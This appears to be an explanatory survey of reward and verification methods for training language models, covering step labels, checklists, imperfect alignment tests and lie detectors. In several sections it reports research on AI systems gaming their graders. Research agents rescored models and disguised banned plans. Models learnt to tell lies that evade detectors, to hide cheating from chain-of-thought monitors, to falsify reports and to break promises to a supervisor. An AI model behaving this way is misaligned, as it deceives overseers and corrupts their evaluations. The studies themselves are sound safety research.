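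| Second-best method | – | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method still did about twice as well on programming as the best human-tuned method. Its result on mathematics is strong evidence that the 0.97 was not just luck on one test. The second method relied on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for programming.

The researchers also tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, in the training system Anthropic uses for its products. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak for the method to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues think a better way of measuring those preferences might help, since they tried only one simple approach. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the models and data used to develop them.

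Wen and colleagues argue that research of this kind is already practical when a problem has a reliable measure of success, and that designing that measure is increasingly the hard part. They are more cautious about judging ideas only by their results. They could still understand the agents' methods, but they expect that optimizing for outcomes alone will eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify, so that scores would improve without scientific understanding improving. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow and testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

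### A follow-up with more protection

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study with stronger protections. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour and proposed training methods, and each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

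Three to five tests measured each behaviour. For each test, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests scores 0.40. One that closes 80%, 35% and 5% has the same ordinary average but scores 0.24, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero. The agents saw the result on each test as well as the combined score.

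The agents never saw the test questions, however, and submitted trained models instead of predictions. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts before each training run. A hidden test, which the agents didn't know about, measured whether the improvement carried over. On this test, the method that scored highest during the search improved on the original model for all ten behaviours. When the agents optimized only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

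The researchers checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating, confirmed it in 39 (2.4%), and excluded those from the reported results. In 26 of the 39, an agent scored the same model again in the hope of a better result. Only this kind of cheating succeeded, and in one case it put a method among the top three on its leaderboard. Other agents copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a banned plan. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring found, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might be harder to catch.

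Even without the cheating attempts, luck affects the best score. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had proposed ideas. But the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied only about four ideas per behaviour and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. Even if both groups' methods were equally good, the agents' best score would tend to be higher.

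Chen and colleagues used results on the hidden test to choose among the leading methods for tests on larger models. Because the hidden test had influenced that choice, they also ran a separate audit that played no part in it. In the audit, another model held new conversations with the trained model, and the results showed improvements for almost every behaviour.

Another experiment used such an audit to guide the search itself. Over about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Luck may account for part of the 65%, since it was the highest score from the search.

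## Verdicts on parts of a response: steps and checklists

A verdict on a long response is a kind of aggregate. A solution with a wrong final answer gets a 0 however many of its steps are correct, and a letter that had to meet five requirements gets a 0 whether it misses one or all five. Verdicts on separate steps or requirements keep this detail, but someone has to provide them, and most training methods then combine them into one number.

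### Step labels in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared final-answer labels with feedback on the reasoning, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, with people's judgments, how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included "there are 2 days in a day".

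The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a trained verifier helped to select one. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Verifier trained on final-answer labels | 16.6 | 12.4 |
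| Imitation of written solutions | Verifier trained on final-answer labels | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of written solutions | Verifier trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation but more faulty reasoning. The figures for reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. For example, the 19.8% figure becomes 7.9% if both raters must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough.

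Only the last two rows compare step labels with final-answer labels, and the difference between them is small. One reason is that the verifier trained on final-answer labels had already learnt to check steps. In its training data, every step of a solution was labelled right or wrong according to the final answer. Yet its judgements agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with labels of the kind it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields where faulty reasoning more often leads to a good result. The step-trained verifier also started from the other verifier's parameters, so it had learnt from both kinds of label.

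Step labels had a clear advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. They used labels only up to the first mistake, so a ten-step solution has 11 possible results: no mistake, or a first mistake at one of the ten steps. Its labels therefore convey at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a verdict on the whole solution.

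The verifier trained on step labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06. The verifier reached 78.2% accuracy on 500 test problems by picking the highest-scoring of many solutions to each. A verifier trained on final-answer labels was clearly worse, and only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent mathematics and science exams, the step-trained verifier reached 72.9%, the answer-trained verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

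These two verifiers learnt from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Their large verifier replaced the human labellers, labelling the steps of a set of solutions and also giving one verdict on each whole solution. A program separately checked the final answers. Verifiers trained on the step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large verifier's overall verdicts were better training data than the program's, because the program accepts right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Step labels therefore beat answer checking partly because they catch such solutions and partly because they show where a mistake is.

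Lightman and colleagues reduced the data needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.6 by concentrating their labeling on wrong solutions that an earlier verifier had scored highly.

They used their verifiers only to choose between finished solutions. Training a model against a step verifier is riskier because the model can learn to exploit the verifier's errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. *BioPRM* (2026) cites two tests, ProcessBench and PRMBench, that have exposed the limitations of learned step verifiers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against declared input and output types. This needs no step labels, but it can enforce only what those types express.

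### Recovering step rewards from totals

Labelling steps takes a lot of human work, so it would help if a learner could get the same information from final results. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that learning from final results need not be statistically much harder than learning from step labels. They treat the result of a response as the sum of hidden rewards for its steps and estimate those rewards by least squares.

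Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had analysed this kind of estimate for a learner that acts in episodes of H steps. At each step the learner is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. It sees which states and actions occurred, but only the sum of the rewards. Suppose there are three kinds of step, with unknown rewards a, b and c:

| Steps in the episode | Total reward |
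|---|---|
| a, a, b | 1.0 |
| b, b, c | 2.1 |
| a, c, c | 2.0 |

The equations 2a + b = 1.0, 2b + c = 2.1 and a + 2c = 2.0 have only one solution: a = 0.2, b = 0.6 and c = 0.9. Overlapping totals can therefore be used to work out the value of each part, as in the coin-weighing problem. But if b and c always occurred together in equal numbers, no number of episodes could separate their values.

Real rewards also vary by chance, so the learner collects many episodes and chooses the rewards r that minimise

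Σ (d_k · r − V_k)² + λ‖r‖²

Here V_k is the total for episode k, and d_k counts how often each kind of step occurred in it. The second term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data.

Jia and colleagues apply least squares to n episodes that some earlier policy has already produced. They don't need to estimate each step's reward correctly, only the average total reward of any policy they might choose. They prove that the error in that average is very likely to be at most a constant times

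H^(3/2) √(C log(M/δ) / n)

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy in question. It is the largest ratio of how often that policy takes an action in a state to how often the earlier policy did.

C compares single steps instead of whole sequences. If a policy always takes an action that the earlier policy took half the time, the ratio for each step can be 2. For a sequence of 20 such steps, the ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, so a guarantee that depended on whole sequences would need far more data. With C, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy still grows in proportion to H³, a factor of up to 1,000 for ten steps. Step labels could therefore save a lot of data in practice without contradicting the theorem.

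The proof assumes that the data are fixed in advance, that the total is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. If a language model's state is defined as the whole text so far, the last state contains the entire response, and Jia and colleagues note that step coverage then becomes essentially the same as sequence coverage. In theory, learning from final results still compares well with learning from step rewards, but either may require an impractical amount of data.

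A learner that collects its own data also does worse with totals alone. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, measure this by regret, the learner's extra loss over K episodes compared with the best fixed policy. They let an adversary change the losses between episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are:

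| What the learner knows in advance | Loss of every step | Total loss only |
|---|---|---|
| How actions lead to new states | H√(SAK) | H²√(SAK) |
| Only the possible states and actions | H²S√(AK) | H³S√(AK) |

The bounds in the first row are the best possible, provided that SA is at least H² in the case of totals. If the regret is H times as large, the learner needs H² times as many episodes to reach the same average loss, or 100 times as many for ten-step episodes. The second row gives the best known bounds, so the true difference there could be smaller or larger. Efroni and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of SAH√K for known transitions and random rewards that follow a fixed distribution, but the algorithm that achieves it is impractical to run.

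Lancewicki and Mansour's method scores an action by the average total loss of the episodes that include it at a given point. That total includes losses from before the action, but these don't depend on the action, so they add noise to the comparison between actions but don't bias it. Apart from the effects of its normalisation and clipping, the same holds for GRPO, which gives every token equal credit.

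### Turning final results into step rewards

A developer who can run the model again can reward steps more directly. The model continues many times from each point in a solution, and a program records how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that each step's reward should be the change in this success rate, not the success rate itself.

Suppose a model chooses between two plans with equal probability. After plan A, it succeeds 80% of the time however it continues. Plan B has two continuations, one that always succeeds and one that always fails, and the model picks between them with equal probability. Before it chooses a plan, its chance of success is 65%.

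| Path | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Plan B, good continuation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

Training on the sum of success rates would favour plan A, although plan B always works with the good continuation. The changes in success rate add up to the final success rate minus 0.65, so they rank the paths correctly. Jia and colleagues also construct a case in which training on success rates produces a policy that scores at least 1/3 below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

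### Checklists

Many requests have several requirements and no single right answer. Suppose a clinic wants a note for a patient. The note must state the correct dose, stay under 80 words, use exactly three bullet points, give the clinic's phone number and avoid abbreviations. The correct dose is essential because a wrong one could harm the patient.

A checklist turns these requirements into five yes-or-no questions, and a program or a language model answers each one separately. Each answer counts as 1 or 0, and the simplest reward is the average of the answers, which gives partial credit. Multiplying them instead gives an all-or-nothing verdict. Other rules can give the dose more weight, or withhold all credit if it is wrong:

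| Note | Average | All or nothing | Dose counts four times | No credit if dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five requirements | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right dose, misses two others | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Wrong dose, meets the other four | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The plain average ranks the dangerous note above the safe one. If these three notes formed a GRPO group, the group average would be 0.8, so training would discourage the safe note and neither encourage nor discourage the dangerous one. The all-or-nothing verdict avoids this but gives the two incomplete notes the same score. Extra weight puts the notes in the right order but still gives a note with the wrong dose half credit, so if every note in a group had the wrong dose, training would reinforce the best-formatted ones. The last rule prevents this if the dose check is reliable, so that check is the one most worth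 automating, for example by comparing the note with the prescription.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with weighted checklists. A larger Qwen model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and rated the importance of each item from 0 to 100. To grade a response, the larger model scored it on each item 25 times, also from 0 to 100, and a program averaged the scores. If code could check an item exactly, the code's result was included in that item's average. The response's final score was the average across all items, weighted by importance. Training used two responses to each request and made the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other.

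The study also used the same larger model to give each response one overall score, again averaged over 25 attempts:

| Test | Before training | One overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requirements that a program can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all requirements met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
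| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist improved every result, while the overall score from the same judge improved none. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the FollowBench result without them was still 73.8. In one example, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the mixture 0.

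Training with feedback from Skywork, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, gave a better score than checklists on AlpacaEval (44.8) but lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5. Models trained on early checklists also sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. Grading took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors, though using five scores per item kept much of the benefit in less than half the time.

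### Many small judgements or one overall judgement

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, examine when a checklist is more reliable than one overall judgement. They trained Command R7B, a model from Cohere, using GRPO and the plain average of yes-or-no items. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and one of two open models from OpenAI judged the responses. They tested the results on IFEval, where Command R7B scored 73.9% before training:

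| Judge | Trained on overall judgements | Trained on checklists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped with the smaller judge but made little difference with the larger one. Training with exact checks by a program reached 88.9%.

To explain this pattern, Dash and colleagues compared the judges' answers with the program's. When judging whole responses, the smaller judge accepted only 47.7% of those that met every requirement and rejected 66.2% of the others. When judging one requirement at a time, it accepted 87.3% of the requirements that a response met and rejected 71.7% of those that the response missed. Part of the difference arises because a judge of the whole response may consider content that the program ignores, such as whether *1984* counts as science fiction. Its judgements can therefore be more useful for training than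 these rates suggest.

Call the acceptance and rejection rates p and q for overall judgements, and p′ and q′ for single items. Dash and colleagues ask how far each kind of reward moves the training update from the one that a perfect all-or-nothing verdict would give. Apart from a factor that both methods share, the expected squared error of an overall judgement is 1 − p for a complete response and 1 − q for an incomplete one. For a checklist it is at most

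[(1 − q′) + (p′ + q′ − 1)m − s]² + 1/(4K)

where K is the number of items, m is the share of requirements that the response meets, and s is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from partial credit and from the judge's tendency to accept or reject too much. The second comes from chance, and its limit assumes that errors on different items are independent. More items reduce only the second term. If the first term alone is larger than the error of an overall judgement, no number of items can make the checklist better by this measure.

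For the clinic's note, the smaller judge's rates give these errors, with the exact value for chance in place of the upper limit:

| Requirements met | Average checklist reward | Error of the checklist | Error of one overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The checklist is far more accurate on complete notes and slightly more accurate on poor ones. It is less accurate on notes that meet three or four requirements, because it gives them a lot of credit when the ideal reward is 0.

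This measure is stricter than GRPO requires, since GRPO only compares responses with each other. On average, a complete note scores 0.12 more than a note that meets four requirements under the checklist, and 0.14 more under an overall judgement, but chance typically shifts the checklist score by about 0.16 and the overall judgement by about 0.5. Relative to the noise, the checklist separates the two notes more than twice as well, which helps to explain why it worked in training. The checklist score still doesn't reflect that a missing phone number matters less than a wrong dose, unless the rule for combining the items accounts for it.

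The quality of the checklist and of the judge both affected the results. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, Command R7B scored 75.1% with its own checklists, 82.4% with checklists by DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with lists of the true requirements. When Command R7B judged its own responses and training also changed how it judged, it learnt to answer "yes" to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Further training on correctly labelled items and a penalty for "yes" answers on failed responses prevented this collapse, and the best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

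### Teaching a verifier to find the mistake

On GSM8K, final-answer labels taught a verifier a lot about individual steps. They seem to teach much less on hard problems, where a wrong solution can look convincing. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, note that such labels can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong but not where the flaw is. A verifier that correctly calls a solution wrong gets the same reward whether it points to the real mistake or to a correct step.

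In one study, a model wrote a solution and a verifier either accepted it or explained what was wrong. The model then revised rejected solutions, for up to 20 rounds. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts improved the final solutions very little.

Their remedy relies on the fact that a model can often find the mistake in an attempt when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the reference solution. The verifier gets only the problem and the attempt, and training makes its comments more like the teacher's. Training also rewards the verifier for correct verdicts. The method needs reference solutions only during training.

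The method had a large effect on problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once but in fewer than 20% of its attempts. On mathematics problems, the model scored 27.4% with the trained verifier and about 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions, it scored 11.5% without a verifier, 11.4% with an untrained one and 42.4% with the trained one.

Wu and Raghunathan also measured the effect of the comments alone by replacing the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varying only the comments. An untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy on these mathematics problems by 5.2 percentage points compared with a bare message that the solution seemed to be wrong. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points.

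They then trained the model that writes the solutions inside this loop, rewarding it for a correct final answer. The model had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and more of the same training didn't help. Training in the loop raised the accuracy of its first attempts, before any comments, from 36.7% to 47.7%.

Much of this improvement didn't depend on reference solutions. On these problems and a harder set combined, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the model commented on its own solutions without ever seeing a reference. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy reached 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% with the model's own comments.

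## Using an imperfect alignment test on whole models or on single responses

A model is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers can test for alignment, for example by giving a model opportunities to lie or cheat, but any such test is sometimes wrong. They can apply the test to single responses during training and penalise those that fail, or apply it once to the finished model and keep or discard the whole model. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that an imperfect test is a good way to select models but a bad way to train them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on how to use such tests, summarises the example he gave.

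### Keeping only the models that pass

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and each idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned one. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

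Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned. A developer who trains one model after another and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model, five times the starting rate. The developer has to train 100/18 ≈ 5.6 models on average.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

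The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds of alignment start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 makes them even.

### Training against the same test

Now suppose the developer trains every model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that, for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the parameters would produce a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably find that change before the larger one needed to align the model. Nearly every model then passes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a model that passes is aligned with probability 10%, the same as without the test.

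The 50% result follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as MacDermott says, a guess about how training behaves.

In his analogy, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the same sentence and the prize, so people who speak no French look up the translation beforehand and claim the money.

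Training on single responses can also use far more feedback than selecting among finished models. At a pass rate of 18%, a verdict on a finished model carries about 0.68 bits, so selection uses about 3.8 bits for each model it accepts. A training run that applies the test to a million responses can receive up to a million bits about what passes. Training can use them to make the model behave better or to teach it what the test misses. Selection changes no parameters, so it can pick a misaligned model that happens to pass the test but can't create one.

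### Weaker tests, limited budgets and ideas that fail together

MacDermott accepts that the real numbers may be much worse. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%.

Using several tests helps if their errors are independent, because the likelihood ratios multiply. In the original example, a model that passes two such tests has a 90% probability of being aligned, and about one model in 11 passes both. In the weaker case, a model has to pass seven tests for that probability to exceed 50%. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, only about one model in 118 passes all seven.

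Few developers could afford that many attempts at a large model. Even in the original example, there is a 37% chance that none of five models passes and a 14% chance that none of ten does. If a developer gives up and releases a model that failed, there is only a 1.2% chance that the model is aligned.

The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. One objection is that alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. Take the extreme version, with a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The first model is still aligned with probability 10%, but each failure is now evidence that all the ideas are bad:

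| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance it is aligned if ideas are independent | Chance it is aligned if all ideas work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.2% |

With unlimited attempts, some model will pass even if no idea works. Averaged over all the attempts that could produce the first pass, the selected model has a 10% chance of being aligned, so selection doesn't help in this extreme case. MacDermott agrees that selection matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubts that every idea would work, even if alignment is easy.

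Real developers use earlier results to choose what to try next instead of picking ideas at random, and they usually look for the highest score instead of any pass. This makes the search faster, but the best score will be partly luck, and the search starts to favour ideas that suit the test. The pressure to suit the test is still much weaker than in training, where the test affects every update.

### When training on a test is the better choice

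One reply to MacDermott is that his example varies only one of the two quantities that training on a test changes. Training may lower the test's likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. If the second effect is larger, training improves the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned.

In the example, if training on the test cuts its likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, training must raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% to match selection. If the ratio falls only to 3, a rise to 25% is enough. Training on the test also makes a pass more likely on the first attempt, which matters to a developer who can make only one.

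A test that any advanced model could fool might still raise the share of aligned models if the developer applies it early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so the easiest way for it to pass may be to behave well, and it may keep those habits as it becomes more capable. Other tests would do harm, such as a penalty for admitting mistakes, which would favour models that hide their mistakes over honest models that make a few.

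*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that developers already train on imperfect tests of alignment, because standard methods reward responses that people or other models rate highly. The essay considers current models fairly well aligned, despite problems such as cheating on long tasks and overselling incomplete work, and takes this as a sign that such training has helped. It quotes Neel Nanda, who argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, so developers can only choose which proxies to use. Several experiments have measured how much a test deteriorates when models are trained on it.

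### Lie detectors in the labelling of training data

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a setting that rewards undetected lies. They collected about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. A lie detector, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, checked the responses. Simulated labellers then preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the detector had missed it, and about 12% of the time when the detector had caught it.

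The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these choices with GRPO, using a reward model that had learnt to predict them. When the lie detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its responses. In one run with a detector that caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of its responses.

Random misses by the detector can't explain the high rate of lying. When the detector catches 70% of lies, the labellers prefer the lie in only about 30% of pairs, so if the misses were random, the model would do better by telling the truth. The model must have learnt which kinds of lie escape detection, and nearly all of its lies did score below the detector's threshold. As with the verifier errors described earlier, mistakes are dangerous when they share a pattern, because a model can learn it.

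Honesty also depended on the training method and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of responses were undetected lies. DPO, which trains on existing pairs of responses instead of the model's own attempts, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Because DPO doesn't generate new lies during training and reward the ones that succeed, it is slower to find the detector's weaknesses. The same limitation usually makes it less effective than GRPO at ordinary tasks.

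Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters, keeping the drift from the starting model roughly constant. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. They ran few experiments at the largest size, but the trend also held for Qwen models with highly sensitive detectors.

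The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar data. For Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of truthful responses at its most sensitive settings. These false alarms waste expert reviewers' time. Another version of the method skips the review and penalises every flagged response, including honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues still found about as little undetected deception with this version as with expert review, roughly 10% to 20% with sensitive detectors.

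### Rewards for an answer that no test can confirm

A verifier can also reward bluffing without making random errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No set of tests can prove that a program is correct, so the model gets the reward for answering "correct" without any check.

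Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's proposed input really exposes a bug. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, for example, the reward for a confirmed bug must be more than about 1.43. If the reward is 1 for both answers, the model gets more reward by calling every program correct.

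The rule held up well in the seven settings where Bottman and Oblomkov tested it, which included two programming models, logic puzzles, and school mathematics where the model could earn a reward for "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in a collapse of honesty, which they define as the model answering honestly in at most 20% of the cases where it could have bluffed.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the reward tracked the quality of each response. In one set of logic puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, the researchers compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random at the same initial rate. All four models trained with the checker became less honest at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In all four trained with the lottery, honesty collapsed. The checker rewarded valid attempts in particular, so the model got better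 at them, p rose, and honesty began to earn more reward than dishonesty. The lottery started with the same average reward but didn't favor valid attempts, so it didn't train the model to produce more of them.

A larger reward for honesty isn't always better, because training on buggy programs also affects answers about correct ones. When pr/b was 3, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. A fixed reward can also become too generous as the model improves, because p rises during training. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. On harder logic puzzles, this kept three models at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

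### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A monitor can check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of cheating, which may be easier to see there than in the final result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but no longer made it obvious in its reasoning.

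That monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its actions. Josh Levy, whom the essay cites, argues that this made concealment the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also seen the code changes, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

An Anthropic experiment gives some support to this idea. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When they trained it against a single monitor, which saw either the finished code alone or the code and the model's reasoning, the model learnt to use its reasoning to evade that monitor. When they trained it against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it evade them. The experiment is a hard test of the monitors because it rewarded the model for deceiving them, but it covers only one model and one kind of task.

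The essay also cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues on predicting when such training is harmful. They found that rewarding a model's reasoning made the reasoning less informative to monitors when that reward conflicted with the reward for the final result. A penalty for mentioning a trick that raises the final reward creates such a conflict, whereas a reward for clear writing rarely conflicts with solving a task.

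### Learning the task or the grader's preference

A model that gets feedback on its responses might learn something more general than how to fool one detector. It might learn to work out which responses the grader (whatever process scores them) will reward, and to give those. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like an aligned one.

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to tell the two apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is the full paper. The researchers make two copies of a model and train both on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company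 leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning towards what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how any model behaved, so they contain no behaviour for the copies to imitate.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

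| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early version when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, and much less honest when they didn't. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. An ordinary honesty test might therefore make the late version look better or worse than the early one, depending on what the model infers the test rewards.

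The researchers also used choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, the late version followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than the early one did, whether the opposing preference came from users, company leaders or an invented European law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase varied between tests, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

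Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models on programming tasks where they could pass by altering the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, which suggests that the models had learnt a broader habit of satisfying graders.

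The results for o3 come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders. The method took a lot of tuning, so a small gap in another model wouldn't prove that it ignores graders. The comparison between early and late versions is more reliable than the size of any single gap, because both versions learnt from the same documents. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase, such as better recall of the documents, and found that none accounted for it.

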